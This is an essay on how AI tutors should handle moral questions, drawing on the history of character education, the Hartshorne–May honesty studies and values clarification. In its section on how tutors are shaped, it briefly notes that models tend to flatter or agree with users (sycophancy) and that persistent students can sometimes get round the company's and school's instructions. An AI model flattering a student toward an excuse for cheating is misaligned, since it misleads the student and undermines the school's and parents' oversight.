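# Should AI tutors teach values, stay neutral, or help students clarify their own?

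## The question and three answers to it

An AI tutor is a chatbot that helps a student learn. Some companies sell tutors made for schools, and others add a study mode to a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Students use them for algebra and essays but also ask them about right and wrong, so someone has to decide beforehand how the tutor should respond. Schools have argued for about a century over how teachers should respond to the same kinds of questions. Some have taught children a list of approved virtues, while others have asked teachers to stay neutral or to help students work out their own values.

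Which of these looks right depends a good deal on the question. Suppose a student types one of the following:

- "Is it wrong to let my friend copy my homework?"
- "Is abortion wrong?"
- "Should I quit the team to look after my grandmother?"

The homework question seems to call for teaching, because the reasons against copying are clear. A contributor to the American journal Education Next, whom schools have often called in after cheating scandals, lists four: cheating gives the cheater an unfair advantage, is dishonest, breaks a trust, and damages the school's rules and order. A student who asks probably half knows the answer already, and may want help in saying no to a friend. A tutor that only set out the case for and against copying would serve that student poorly.

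Few people would want the abortion question handled that way. A Gallup poll in May 2026 found that 49% of American adults considered abortion morally acceptable, 41% considered it wrong, and 8% thought it depended on the situation. Among Democrats, 73% considered it acceptable, compared with 18% of Republicans. Writers disagree about whether a split like this is enough to make a question open. Still, a tutor that taught either answer would go against the convictions of many families whose children use it, so neutrality seems the natural policy.

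Polls don't cover whether a particular student should quit a team to help a sick grandmother. The answer depends on how ill she is, who else could help, what the student has promised the team and how much playing matters to the student. Two ordinary rules, keep your promises and help people in need, conflict here. A tutor can usefully help the student see what they care about most, which is what clarification means.

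Any one of these policies, applied to all three questions, gives a bad result in at least one case. A tutor that always teaches values will tell students what to think about abortion. One that is always neutral will present copying as a matter of opinion. One that always helps students clarify their own values may help a student who prizes friendship above fairness feel comfortable sharing the homework. Many people already distinguish between moral questions in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026) reports that people are more likely to think a disagreement has only one correct side when it concerns robbery than when it concerns abortion. The difference correlates with how strongly they hold the belief and how much consensus they think there is. People can be wrong about which questions have answers, but these findings still put the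 burden of proof on anyone who wants a single rule.

### Three positions and the fear behind each

The argument for teaching values is that schools inevitably influence children, so they should try to influence them well. School takes up about a third of a child's waking time, as the contributor to Education Next points out, and a school that declined to promote honesty would still influence its students, probably for the worse. People who hold this view fear relativism. They expect a child who never hears an adult call anything wrong to conclude that nothing is. The contributor describes a mother who called a radio programme about her son, a fifth-grader who had taken money from classmates' backpacks. His teacher asked her to leave the matter to the school, which had decided to call the theft "uncooperative behavior" and warn him that it would make him unpopular. This is one phone call,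 retold by an advocate, so it isn't evidence of how often schools behave like this, but it illustrates what character educators fear. The same writer has met teachers who excuse shared schoolwork as loyalty to friends, and the student with the homework question may well be hoping for that excuse.

Defenders of neutrality agree that teachers have influence, but see this as a reason for them to keep their opinions on disputed questions to themselves. Pupils cannot walk out, they are used to believing the teacher, and those in a public school come from families that disagree with one another. The main fear is indoctrination. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, the philosopher of education Michael Hand quotes the classic warning against "implanting the teacher's values in the vulnerable minds of the children", from Matthew Lipman, Ann Margaret Sharp and Frederick Oscanyan, who designed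 philosophy lessons for children. They also worried that a teacher who keeps putting forward her own view will eventually end the discussion. Defenders of neutrality argue that students practice judging for themselves when they hear the best arguments on each side from someone who is not pushing one. In the United States, according to EBSCO's *Values, Character, and Moral Education*, the fear of indoctrination led people in the 1960s and 1970s to reject moral education altogether.

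Supporters of clarification believe that a value guides a person's life only if they hold it as their own. Children already get conflicting advice from parents, friends, churches and screens. Preaching adds one more opinion, and supporters fear that it abandons the child to decide without help, just as silence does. They want the adult to stay with the student through the decision, asking about alternatives and consequences without passing judgement. The values clarification method turned this approach into classroom exercises from 1966. According to EBSCO, its originators meant it as a middle course between indoctrination and complete neutrality. The approach is attractive for the grandmother question, where the student knows most of the relevant facts and will have to live with the result. Opponents reply that leaving children to build a morality out of their own preferences also abandons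 them, since earlier generations have already worked much of it out.

### What the words mean

Much of this disagreement arises because people use the words "value" and "moral standard" loosely. A value is something a person cares about and is guided by, such as loyalty, family or winning. A moral standard is a rule of conduct that people hold themselves and others to, such as "do not cheat". In the homework question, a value (loyalty to a friend) conflicts with a moral standard.

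Teaching is directive when the teacher aims to bring students to accept a claim, and non-directive otherwise. Hand would teach "do not cheat" directively, because he thinks the reasons for it are decisive, and "do not eat meat" non-directively, because he thinks the arguments are inconclusive. Directive teaching can be gentle, as in Hand's example of a maths teacher who never gives her pupils the answer but knows what it is and steers them towards it. Companies often design AI tutors to ask questions and hold back answers, but these tutors can still be directive. A tutor that responds to the homework question with "How would this look to someone who did the work alone?" is teaching directively.

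Procedural neutrality is a narrower idea, a rule that the teacher runs a fair discussion and keeps her own view to herself. A teacher who tells the class what she thinks about abortion, and adds that they should not take her word for it, breaks this rule, though her teaching is still non-directive. Neutrality in the sense of having no influence is impossible. According to EBSCO, every school works from some core values and passes them on, openly or otherwise. The rule of fair discussion itself teaches students to listen and to give reasons.

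To indoctrinate someone is to get them to hold a belief in a way that does not rest on the reasons for and against it, or that shuts those reasons out. On this account, which has rivals, teaching a true belief can still be indoctrination. For example, a tutor could indoctrinate a student into honesty by flattering or frightening them. Persuading someone with good reasons is therefore not indoctrination, and Hand defends directive moral teaching on this ground. In a reply to him, the philosophy educators Sowey and Lockrobin agree that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrination. But they argue that the risk remains whenever a teacher mistakes a controversial standard for a settled one, and that this happens in many realistic cases.

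Relativism is the view that no moral judgement is correct except relative to a person or a culture. People often confuse it with tolerance and with uncertainty, and the abortion question is a good place to pull the three apart. A tutor could reply:

- "That depends on the culture you belong to." This is relativism.
- "People disagree about this, and you should not try to stop others living by their own view." This is a call for tolerance.
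- "The arguments are difficult and I am not sure which side is right." This is uncertainty.

Moral relativism, tolerance and uncertainty do not imply one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains tolerance as a policy of not interfering when other people act on moral judgements that we reject. Because tolerance is itself a moral demand, a consistent relativist has to allow that it may hold in one society and not in another, while someone who firmly believes in moral truths can count tolerance among them. Some studies do find relativists more tolerant on average, but this does not show that either view follows from the other. Someone who is unsure whether abortion is wrong usually supposes that there is an answer they have not found, whereas a relativist denies that any single answer holds for everyone. A tutor can therefore be neutral without being relativist, although a student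 who only ever gets balanced summaries could easily mistake its neutrality for relativism.

### What a tutor's answer depends on

A school that hires a teacher can ask about her views and then trust her judgement. With an AI tutor, different people control the layers a policy must pass through before it reaches a student.

A company first trains a large neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and the network picks up the moral vocabulary, arguments and prejudices of the people who wrote it. The company then trains this model further. People, or other models working from written guidelines, grade sample answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the graders favour balance on abortion and directness about cheating, the model will tend to answer that way before any school adapts it.

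A company or school then gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that apply before the student types anything. The instructions might be to offer hints but not finished work, or to avoid sharing personal opinions on contested political issues. Two products that run on the same model can treat the homework question quite differently because their system prompts differ.

A school may then add settings such as an age band, a list of blocked topics, a teacher's notes for one assignment, or a copy of the honour code. Some of these reach the model as extra text. Others work outside it, such as a filter that catches any message about abortion and sends back a fixed suggestion to talk to an adult. None of these settings apply when the student opens a general assistant at home, as most do. The advocacy group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March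 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), and 78% reported using AI on a device of their own and 44% on a school computer or tablet.

The last layer is the student's own wording, together with the earlier conversation and anything the product has stored about them. "Is it wrong to let my friend copy my homework?" is fairly open. "My friend's mum is in hospital and she'll fail without my answers, so I'm just being a good friend, right?" invites a yes, and models tend to agree with or flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers try to train models to put the company's instructions above the school's and the school's above the student's, but a persistent student can sometimes get round them. Chance also affects the answer, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. So a company or a school can only set tendencies in advance, and it has to test the tutor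 to find out what answers they produce.

### How a tutor differs from a teacher

A child meets dozens of teachers, whose leanings partly cancel out, while a chatbot's leanings do not. In a Common Sense Media survey, 40% of young people named ChatGPT as the AI they used most, so a slight lean in one company's model can push millions of students in the same direction. Sowey and Lockrobin worry about treating an open question as closed, and that mistake does far more harm when one company makes it for so many students.

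The conversation is also private. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 in a national study had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63% of those had told no one. Privacy lets a student raise something too embarrassing for the classroom. It also removes the classmates who might object and the parent or colleague who might notice a bad lesson. The neutral teacher of the classroom tradition relied on students to disagree with each other, but a student alone with a chatbot has no classmates to disagree with.

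Like a good teacher, an AI tutor can fit its answer to a student's age, vocabulary and stated beliefs, but it can do so for every student at once, with nobody comparing the answers. If it tells a devout student that abortion is wrong and a secular one that it is fine, it has behaved like a relativist, whatever its makers intended. It may also misjudge a student's age. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, yet more than a third of American nine-year-olds have used a chatbot or an AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

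It is harder to tell how often students bring such questions to a chatbot. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. Of these, 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice. The Common Sense Media figures from the following spring are much higher. Among the 86% who used AI, 85% had used it for schoolwork, 49% for advice on decisions about their future and 37% to discuss feelings or personal problems. That last group is about a third of everyone surveyed. The later date probably explains some of the gap, but the Common Sense survey also included younger children, covered every kind of AI and asked about each kind of advice separately. Neither survey lists moral questions as a use. The closest category is advice about the future, which fits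 the grandmother question well. Only 5% would go to a chatbot first for that kind of advice, so for most students the tutor is a second opinion. Schoolwork and advice are also hard to separate. A 15-year-old in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) uses chatbots to write practice test questions for him, and when he was frightened about a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be all right.

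## Teaching virtues directly and the first large test, 1917 to 1930

American schools of the 1910s and 1920s taught values openly, and many educators wanted an agreed list to teach from. An anonymous businessman offered $5,000 for the best moral code for children. *Character Education in the United States* (Fairchild, 2006) reports that seventy educators spent a year writing codes and fifty-two submitted one. The teaching guide *1916 Children's Code of Morality* lists a Supreme Court justice and a Yale professor of moral philosophy among the judges. The judges chose the entry of William J. Hutchins, a professor in Ohio who later led Berea College in Kentucky.

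Hutchins's "Children's Morality Code", published in 1917, set out ten "laws of right living". They covered truth, reliability, duty, kindness, good health, self-control, self-reliance, sportsmanship, teamwork and good workmanship. Each law included first-person promises, such as "I will not cheat, nor pretend, nor sneak". This is directive teaching, but the code often gives reasons for its rules. For example, children should play fair because unfair play takes away the loser's fun and the winner's self-respect. Many of the reasons appeal to the good of the country. Children should look after their health because the nation needs people fit for work, and each law describes what "the Good American" does. A version in circulation by 1924 added an eleventh law, loyalty.

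Schools tried to work codes like this into the whole school day. They also set up student clubs, hoping that peer pressure would get children to practise the virtues, according to a review from ASCD, an American association of educators. In 1918 the same donor offered $20,000 for the best method of character education, and a plan from Iowa won. By the end of the 1920s most school systems required students, by rule or law, to take part in a character programme.

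Several worries prompted this activity. Nineteenth-century public schools had taught morality from the Bible, and as they became more secular, teachers had to explain why stealing was wrong without mentioning God's punishment. Factory work had separated parents from their children for much of the day. Immigration, the First World War and the Bolshevik Revolution made many people fear for social order. Employers joined in too. Fairchild describes the Ford Motor Company's English School, which immigrant workers had to attend to share in the profits and which was meant to make them forget their former national differences. The Code's "Good American" belongs to the same campaign, and it is hard to separate the Code's moral teaching from its teaching about being American.

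### How the Inquiry caught children cheating

Nobody had good evidence that any of this changed how children behaved. In 1923 twelve specialists in education and psychology met in New York and recommended a study of children's actual conduct, using laboratory methods. The Institute of Social and Religious Research, with money from John D. Rockefeller, hired Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist. Their Character Education Inquiry ran at Teachers College, Columbia University, from 1924 to 1929, and they published the results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930.

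They joined an existing dispute about how children learn honesty. William Kilpatrick, a philosopher at the same college, held that a teacher could make a child honest, and that the child would then act honestly in any situation that called for it. May suspected that children learn separate habits, which carry over only between situations that have something in common. If May was right, a child who had learned not to cheat in arithmetic might still cheat at games.

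The study of deceit covered 10,865 pupils, mostly in grades 5 to 8 (roughly ages 10 to 14), and each took part for about four hours. ASCD says they came from 23 communities, but Fairchild lists 23 school populations, some from the same community. The list includes a suburb with very rich and very poor families, an orphanage, several private schools and a school in a crowded district of recent Russian Jewish immigrants.

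Hartshorne and May needed situations in which children could cheat and feel unobserved, but would leave evidence. In their most dependable classroom method, pupils took a test, such as a vocabulary test of 120 questions, and the researchers secretly copied every paper. At a later lesson an examiner returned the originals with an answer key and had the pupils mark their own work unsupervised. Any answer that no longer matched the copy showed that the pupil had cheated, and the number of changes showed how much. Another method used puzzles that pupils had to solve with their eyes shut. The odds of solving one of these three times in a row without looking were 1 in 4,096, so the researchers took success as a sign of peeping. They also gave slightly different tests to adjacent desks to catch children copying from their neighbours, but dropped this method because the results were so hard to interpret.

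Other tests took place in athletic contests, at parties and in work done at home. To test for stealing, the examiner handed each child a box of puzzles that also contained a dime, apparently left over from a puzzle the class was not using. The children returned the boxes to a large container at the front. The examiner had numbered the boxes by seat and could check which dimes were missing. To test for lying, the researchers asked children whether they had cheated. One of the Inquiry's rules was that examiners should guard against being deceptive themselves. The planted dime seems to conflict with this rule, and Hartshorne and May admitted that no technique met all of their rules.

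The second volume covered tests of service and self-control, given to a smaller group of pupils. In the school kit test, each child received a pencil case with ten articles, as a present from "a friend of the school". The teacher then said that children elsewhere had no such things, and that anyone who wished could put some, all or none of the articles into an envelope for them. The giving seemed anonymous, but hidden marks let the researchers trace each gift. Other tests compared how hard children worked for themselves and for their class. To test self-control, a small safe with a penny inside sat on each desk during a long written test, and the examiner noted who touched the dial too early.

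### What Hartshorne and May found

The correlation between children's scores on any two honesty tests was only about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. The two tests therefore shared about 4% of their variation (0.20 squared). The tests of service were also weakly correlated with one another.

Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was not a single trait. Under their doctrine of specificity, a child's conduct depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on how far the child sees what the act implies. They measured moral knowledge with separate tests, described in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1927), and found no specific relation between an individual's moral knowledge and conduct. Standards and behaviour were related only at the level of groups.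 A student who learns from an AI tutor that copying is wrong may therefore still copy.

Members of clubs that claimed to teach honesty cheated about as much as other children. Hartshorne and May wrote that "mere urging" by teachers, or discussion of ideals of honesty, had no necessary relation to conduct, and that the usual ways of instilling ideals "probably do little good". They thought some might do harm. The same passage calls the teaching of ideals desirable and necessary, though people often remember it as a verdict against all moral teaching. Hartshorne and May wanted schools to create regular situations in which honest behaviour came naturally and succeeded, to discuss with children how honest and dishonest acts affect other people, and to build up the group's morale. They also found that suitable teaching could make pupils more helpful to one another, at least for a time.

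The Inquiry tells us less about whether the Code worked than its reputation suggests, because it did not randomly assign some classes to learn the ten laws and others to go without, and then compare them. The Inquiry itself said that it had run no conclusive experiments on forms of behaviour or on character as a whole. Children had joined the clubs, or their parents had enrolled them, so members may have differed from non-members beforehand. A club that took in the worst cheats and improved them to the average would have produced exactly the result that the Inquiry reported. The more flattering comparisons have the same weakness. Children in Sunday schools behaved more honestly than others, and pupils at the progressive schools cheated less than those at most conventional ones, but their families may have differed in many other ways. The same caution applies to the finding that children of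 southern European parents cheated more in class than children of northern European or American-born parents. That finding suited the fears of the period, but the Inquiry also found that honesty was strongly related to social and economic background.

The conclusion about teaching also doesn't follow from the low correlations. A correlation measures whether the same children are the more honest ones in each test. If a lesson cut every child's cheating by the same amount in every situation, the correlations would not change. The low correlations are a reason to doubt that honesty carries over on its own from arithmetic to games, but they can't show that a school that taught honesty in both would fail.

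### Is honesty a general trait after all?

The Inquiry's own data soon gave reasons to doubt the doctrine of specificity. In *General and Specific Factors in Character* (1934), J. B. Maller, who had worked on the Inquiry, applied the psychologist Charles Spearman's test of whether one common factor could explain a pattern of correlations. Maller thought that one could, and described it as a readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later. In *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963), Roger Burton reanalyzed the honesty tests without the least reliable ones and found that a single factor accounted for more than a third of the variation in the rest. He concluded that people do have some general tendency to be honest, though he agreed with Hartshorne and May that nobody is simply honest or dishonest.

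In the early 1980s the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton and colleagues made the most general version of this argument. They said that a single test is a poor measure of anything, and that researchers should combine many tests before looking for consistency. When they combined the five tests of service, the total score correlated 0.61 with the children's reputation for altruism among teachers and classmates.

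Suppose each score has one part that reflects what a child brings to every test, and another that depends on the particular test and on luck. With a correlation of 0.20 between tests, the shared part makes up 0.2 of the variance (a measure of spread) and the rest makes up 0.8. When ten tests are added up, the shared part is the same in each, so it becomes ten times as large and its variance a hundred times as large, or 20. The other parts vary independently and partly cancel out, so their variances only add up, to 8. The shared part now makes up 20 out of 28, or 0.71, of the total's variance, which is the expected correlation between that total and the total of ten other tests. In general, when *k* tests have an average correlation of *r*, two such totals correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

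| Tests in each total | Correlation between two totals | Correlation between one total and a single new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Readers tend to overlook the last column, which rises slowly and can never pass 0.45, however many tests go into the total. Ten observations of a student predict fairly well how honest she will be over a year, but they are a poor guide to whether she will copy tonight's homework. Rushton was interested in the first prediction, while Hartshorne and May had stressed how poor the second is, so both can largely be right.

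Combining scores from several tests does not show what the tests measure in common. It might be honesty, but it could also be intelligence. The Inquiry found that more intelligent children cheated less, and a child who already knows the answers has less reason to change them. The mood of a class could also push the same children towards honesty or cheating in several tests at once. Even a perfectly consistent trait might not come from anything schools teach.

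Recent research has not ended the dispute. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (2024), Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues measured the dishonesty of 1,916 people three times, up to three years apart, in games where people could gain by lying and nobody could prove that a given person had lied. They reported "notable consistency in dishonest behavior" (quoted in Boing Boing's *Study shows cheaters gonna cheat*, 2025). But the games closely resembled one another, so the result is weak evidence about whether someone who lies in them would also steal a dime. In *Who Cheats?* (2024), Keller and Kiss concluded that adolescents' dishonesty was more spontaneous and less predictable than researchers had thought, and probably a product of the situation. However, they examined background characteristics, not whether the same adolescent cheats repeatedly.

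The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris make a distinction that fits these results fairly well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, they accept that people have stable "local" traits, which apply to a narrow kind of situation, but doubt that most people have virtues or vices that show up consistently across every relevant situation. On that view, a student could be reliably honest in exams and reliably dishonest about homework.

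### The "bag of virtues"

Reports from schools suggest that classroom practice changed little in the decade after the Inquiry, but by the 1950s character education curricula had nearly disappeared. In the 1960s the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who wanted schools to develop moral reasoning instead, used Hartshorne and May's findings to argue against reviving those curricula. He said traditional character education offered children a "bag of virtues". He reasoned that if almost everyone cheats sometimes, and honesty in one situation barely predicts honesty in another, then calling a child "honest" is praise and doesn't describe a trait that a teacher can strengthen.

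That part of the argument depends on the Inquiry's low correlations, and the reanalyses weaken it. Kohlberg also objected that every educator puts different virtues in the bag, and that people can use virtue words to describe the same act in opposite ways, one calling it integrity and another stubbornness. The reanalyses don't address this objection. Lapsley and Narvaez, in *Character Education*, treat the bag of virtues as a philosophical problem, separate from the psychological problem with traits.

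A student deciding whether to let a friend copy homework faces the kind of conflict Kohlberg had in mind. Sharing the homework looks like kindness and loyalty, and refusing looks like honesty. By 1924 the Children's Morality Code required all three. Its rule for conflicting loyalties was to put loyalty to humanity first, but that is little help to a twelve-year-old whose friend is waiting for the answers. A character educator can fairly reply that virtues sometimes conflict without being arbitrary. The Code included reasons against cheating, and a teacher could use them to explain why loyalty doesn't require a student to help a friend cheat.

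## Values clarification, from 1966

Values clarification began in 1966 with *Values and Teaching*, by the American educator Louis Raths and two of his students, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon. They wanted teachers to lead each student through a process of working out their own values, instead of handing values down. Kohlberg first proposed using his theory of moral reasoning in schools the same year, but teachers took up the rival method far more readily. In 1972 Simon, Leland Howe and Howard Kirschenbaum published *Values Clarification*, a handbook of classroom exercises that sold even better than the first book.

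### Dewey, Rogers and the origins of the method

Raths had been writing about values since 1940 and started from the ideas of the philosopher John Dewey. Taffee traces Dewey's influence in *Values Clarification Ten Years Later*, a 1976 dissertation. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey pointed out that "to value" has two senses in English: to prize something, or hold it dear, and to appraise it, or judge its worth. He thought people needed to do both, so that they would weigh their desires against the likely consequences. He had also written that teachers should help children acquire ideas in a way that moves them to act. Raths turned prizing, appraising and acting into a test for whether a person really holds a value. The test had five parts in 1963 and seven in the 1966 book, and the main addition was that the person must have chosen the value freely.

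The other influence was Carl Rogers, a psychotherapist who thought that growing up damages people's ability to value things for themselves. According to Dabdoub's *Apuntes para una historia de la Clarificación de valores* (2021), Rogers believed that small children know what they like and, to a large extent, what is good for them. Later they absorb values from parents, schools, churches and advertisers, often to be loved or accepted. His examples included loving one's neighbour, making money and drinking Coca-Cola. Adults who have absorbed enough of these values, some of them contradictory, no longer trust their own experience. Rogers tried to give clients a setting where nobody judged them, so they could find out what they themselves valued.

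Writers disagree about whether Dewey or Rogers influenced values clarification more. Taffee considers Dewey's influence on the seven criteria beyond question. Kazepides (1977), in *The Logic of Values Clarification*, calls the connection with Dewey superficial and thinks the method comes nearly entirely from Rogers. The structure of the criteria does seem to be Dewey's, while the teacher's accepting manner is much closer to Rogers. Kazepides is right, though, that the method leaves out part of Dewey's thinking. Dewey's final test of a moral claim was the welfare of society, and none of the seven criteria concerns whether a choice is good for anyone else.

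### Why the founders gave up on persuasion and example

Raths thought that unclear values caused much of the trouble teachers had with their pupils. He could not say what a healthy set of values would look like, so he borrowed an idea from medicine, where people agree more easily about sickness than about health. He listed eight kinds of behaviour as symptoms: apathy, flightiness, extreme conformity, nagging dissent, persistent underachievement, playing a role, extreme doubt and extreme inconsistency. He predicted that children who clarified their values would become more purposeful, enthusiastic and proud, and researchers later tested this prediction.

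The founders blamed the confusion on the number of voices competing for a child's attention, and argued that the usual methods of moral education could not cope with it. The 1972 handbook, which Suttle (1982), in *Moral Education Versus Values Clarification*, quotes at length, considers three of these methods:

- Moralising, or passing one's own values on directly, works best when all the adults in a child's life agree. When they disagree, the child has to choose between them without having learned how. Moralising also tends to produce children who repeat the approved words and act differently.
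- Leaving children alone to find their own values spares them the preaching, but they suffer a good deal of conflict and confusion, and they want help.
- Setting a good example is important, but a child sees many examples and has to decide which to follow.

Harmin and Simon (1967), in an article that shares the book's title, *Values and Teaching*, describe how teachers told pupils to be kind to smaller children and not to litter, while the country used force abroad and businesses polluted the air. Their evidence that moralising had failed was thin. They appealed to "a quick public survey", which seems to have meant casual observation. They could have cited stronger evidence from Hartshorne and May, who had found that urging children to be honest had no necessary relation to their conduct.

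The founders also had an argument that rested on a definition rather than on evidence. They defined a value as something a person has freely chosen, so they held that persuasion, rules, religious dogma and appeals to conscience could not produce values. By that definition, someone who was brought up to tell the truth, and has done so for sixty years without ever considering the alternative, does not value honesty. The argument shows why a teacher might want more than obedience, but it doesn't show that traditional teaching fails to make people honest.

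Values clarification also suited its time because it promised not to impose anything. Dabdoub retells a retired American teacher's memory of younger colleagues who used to tell her that their values differed from hers. She would ask whether they could at least teach honesty, kindness and responsibility, but she couldn't persuade them, because teaching any kind of morality now counted as imposing one's values on children. Kirschenbaum and his colleagues later explained that they had been reacting to the indoctrination that led to the horrors of the Second World War. Values clarification appealed to teachers who shared these worries but didn't want to ignore moral questions altogether.

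### The seven criteria

A belief, attitude or activity must meet all seven criteria to count as a value. The first three concern choosing, the next two prizing, and the last two acting.

1. Choosing freely. The student must have chosen without coercion, so that the value would still guide them when nobody in authority was watching. A student who refuses to share homework only for fear of detention has not met this condition.
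2. Choosing from alternatives. There must have been something else the student could have chosen, and they must have known about it.
3. Choosing after considering the consequences. The student has to think through what each alternative would lead to. A choice made on impulse doesn't count, however strong the feeling behind it.
4. Prizing and cherishing. The student must be happy with the choice. This rules out the lesser of two evils, which people may choose with care and still wish they could have avoided.
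5. Affirming. The student must be willing to tell other people about the choice when asked. Someone who is ashamed to admit to a belief does not fully value it.
6. Acting on the choice. It must affect how the student spends time, money or effort. A student who praises democracy but never does anything about it has a belief in democracy, and not yet a value.
7. Repeating. The student must act on the choice on several occasions, in a way that forms a pattern. One pottery class does not make pottery a value.

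Anything that fails even one of these seven criteria is only a "value indicator", the founders' term for the goals, feelings, interests and worries that might grow into values. Raths accepted that by this standard most people have few values. The teacher's task was to listen for indicators and help students turn them into values. All the criteria concern how a student holds a value, so a student could meet them with a commitment to generosity or to getting rich. The founders intended this, and said that how people came by their ideas was a more fundamental question for them than what those ideas were.

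### Questions, votes and interviews

The basic technique was the clarifying response, a short reply that makes a student think again about something they have just said or done. *Values and Teaching* listed thirty, and Harmin and Simon suggested several in their 1967 article, such as "Is that something you are proud of?" and "Did you think through any alternatives?" Taffee reproduces the book's example of a student who says he is going to college. Replying "Good for you" ends the discussion, but asking whether he has considered any alternatives may help him see whether he wants to go or is just doing what everyone does. Raths recommended asking one or two questions at a time, for two or three minutes at most. The teacher should then accept the answer, say that they now understood the student better, and leave the student thinking. According to Kazepides, the founders also advised teachers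 against questions that begin with "why".

A value sheet did the same job for a whole class. It had a short, provocative text followed by questions. One sheet used the German pastor Martin Niemöller's statement about not speaking up when "they" came for the Communists, the Jews, the trade unionists and the Catholics. Harmin and Simon then asked students whether they would like to speak up about anything in their own school, and how they would do it. Another sheet reported that Americans spent about 50% more on dog food than on baby food. Students without dogs had to say whether anything they bought would sound just as silly in a newspaper. Harmin and Simon admitted that these questions made students uncomfortable, and thought this was good for learning.

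The 1972 handbook added quicker exercises. In values voting, the teacher reads out a series of questions and students answer with hand signals. In *Values Clarification Exercise*, a later handout, participants hold up sheets marked YES or NO to show whether they would stay at a party that served alcohol, then at one where people were using marijuana, then cocaine, so that each person discovers at what point they would leave. In rank ordering, students rank several options by preference, which forces them to choose between things they might otherwise say they valued equally. They can explain their ranking to the class. In a public interview, a volunteer sits in front of the class and answers the teacher's questions about their life and beliefs. The volunteer can stop at any time and can ask the teacher the same questions.

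Some exercises started from the students' own lives. In one, students listed twenty things they loved to do and marked them with a code. In *What Do You Value?* (1976), a version for readers of the computer magazine *Creative Computing*, a 1 meant that the activity cost more than $5 each time, a 2 that it involved some risk, and a 3 that their parents might have listed it too. Harmin and Simon also had students hand in a weekly "thought sheet" on any subject, which the teacher did not grade. On one, a fourth-grader wrote, "I feel frightened when I win a game sometimes."

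Such questions can be intrusive, so students always had the right to pass. This is one of three ground rules in *Ethics and Values Clarification*, Eastern Illinois University's guide for session leaders. The other two are that the leader also takes part and that each person's answer "is the right answer for that person at that time". The last rule can be read as a courtesy, meaning that nobody in the room will correct you, but critics read it literally, which makes it relativism.

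### The grandmother question

In the invented conversation below, the student who wondered whether to quit the team to look after her grandmother asks a teacher trained in this method for advice. The number after each question shows which criterion it addresses.

"Is this your own idea, or does someone want you to do it?" the teacher asks (1). The student says that nobody has asked her, but her mother looks exhausted. "What could you do apart from quitting?" (2). She hadn't thought about that, but she could miss practice on Tuesdays and Thursdays, or ask her cousin to help at weekends. "What would happen if you did either?" (3). If she quit now, the team would be short of players for the rest of the season, and her grandmother, who likes hearing about the games, might feel guilty. If she missed only the two practices, she might lose her starting place.

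"Which of these would you be glad to have done?" (4). She says she would be glad of the afternoons with her grandmother, but not proud of walking out on the team. "Could you tell your coach what you've just told me?" (5). She could, though not in front of the others. "Is there anything you could do about it this week?" (6). She decides to see the coach on Monday. "And would you keep it up once the season gets busy?" (7). She isn't sure. The teacher says that he now understands better what matters to her, and ends the conversation.

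A teacher would ordinarily ask only one or two of these questions. The full set shows the method's strength, because the student came in with two options and leaves with others she thought of herself. She is invented, though, and a real student would find a compromise less easily. The teacher never says whether a granddaughter owes her grandmother this care, or how much a promise to a team should count. If the student had answered the same questions and decided to go on playing and leave everything to her mother, he would have accepted that too.

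### What the teacher could and could not say

*Values and Teaching* told teachers to keep "all hints of 'good' or 'right' or 'acceptable'" out of their clarifying responses. In practice, according to ASCD, teachers withheld their opinions for fear of influencing students, and were to respect whatever values the students reached. The founders Harmin and Simon were less strict about opinions, writing in 1967 that teachers need not always conceal their values or avoid arguing for them, but that moralising and good examples were not enough. The book's 1978 edition, quoted in Ryan's *Incoherence and Contradiction in the Values Clarification Movement* (1989), said that a teacher should accept the student as a person, but that this did not mean approving of everything the student said or did.

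The rule was hardest to apply to questions like the one about copying homework. *Values and Teaching* includes a sample lesson, which Kazepides reprints, on whether to be honest in tests. The class lists four options, including being honest only some of the time, and the teacher asks them to consider the consequences of each. A student, Ginger, then asks whether they can decide for themselves to cheat in this class. The teacher says no. They may choose dishonesty as a value, but he values honesty and will insist on it in his tests. Ginger asks how they can then decide for themselves.

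The founders answered that students were free to choose their values but not always to act on them. They wrote that adults had to stop a child from acting on a value most people found unacceptable. This protects tests from cheating, but it fits badly with the sixth criterion, because a student who may not act on a choice cannot turn it into a value. Students also learn no reasons against cheating, only that this teacher happens to dislike it and can punish them.

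### How the method spread and changed

Teachers bought the books in large numbers. ASCD puts sales of one handbook at 600,000 copies, which is extremely rare for a book on teaching methods, and Dabdoub reports nearly half a million for *Values and Teaching*. Mauermann, a German writer on moral education, cites a 1974 estimate that hundreds, if not thousands, of teacher-training seminars already covered the method. A German translation of *Values and Teaching* came out in 1976. The founders and their followers wrote articles in magazines for scout leaders, Catholic catechists and home economists, and showed how to use the method in maths, French and drug education. According to Kirschenbaum, more than a million high-school students took a life-skills course that he and Barbara Glaser published in 1978.

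These figures measure how many people encountered the method, not how often or how well teachers used it. ASCD considers the method's effect on classroom practice difficult to judge. Taffee attributes its popularity more to the exercises than to the theory, and Dabdoub adds that teachers needed no moral training to run the exercises and that some government money was available.

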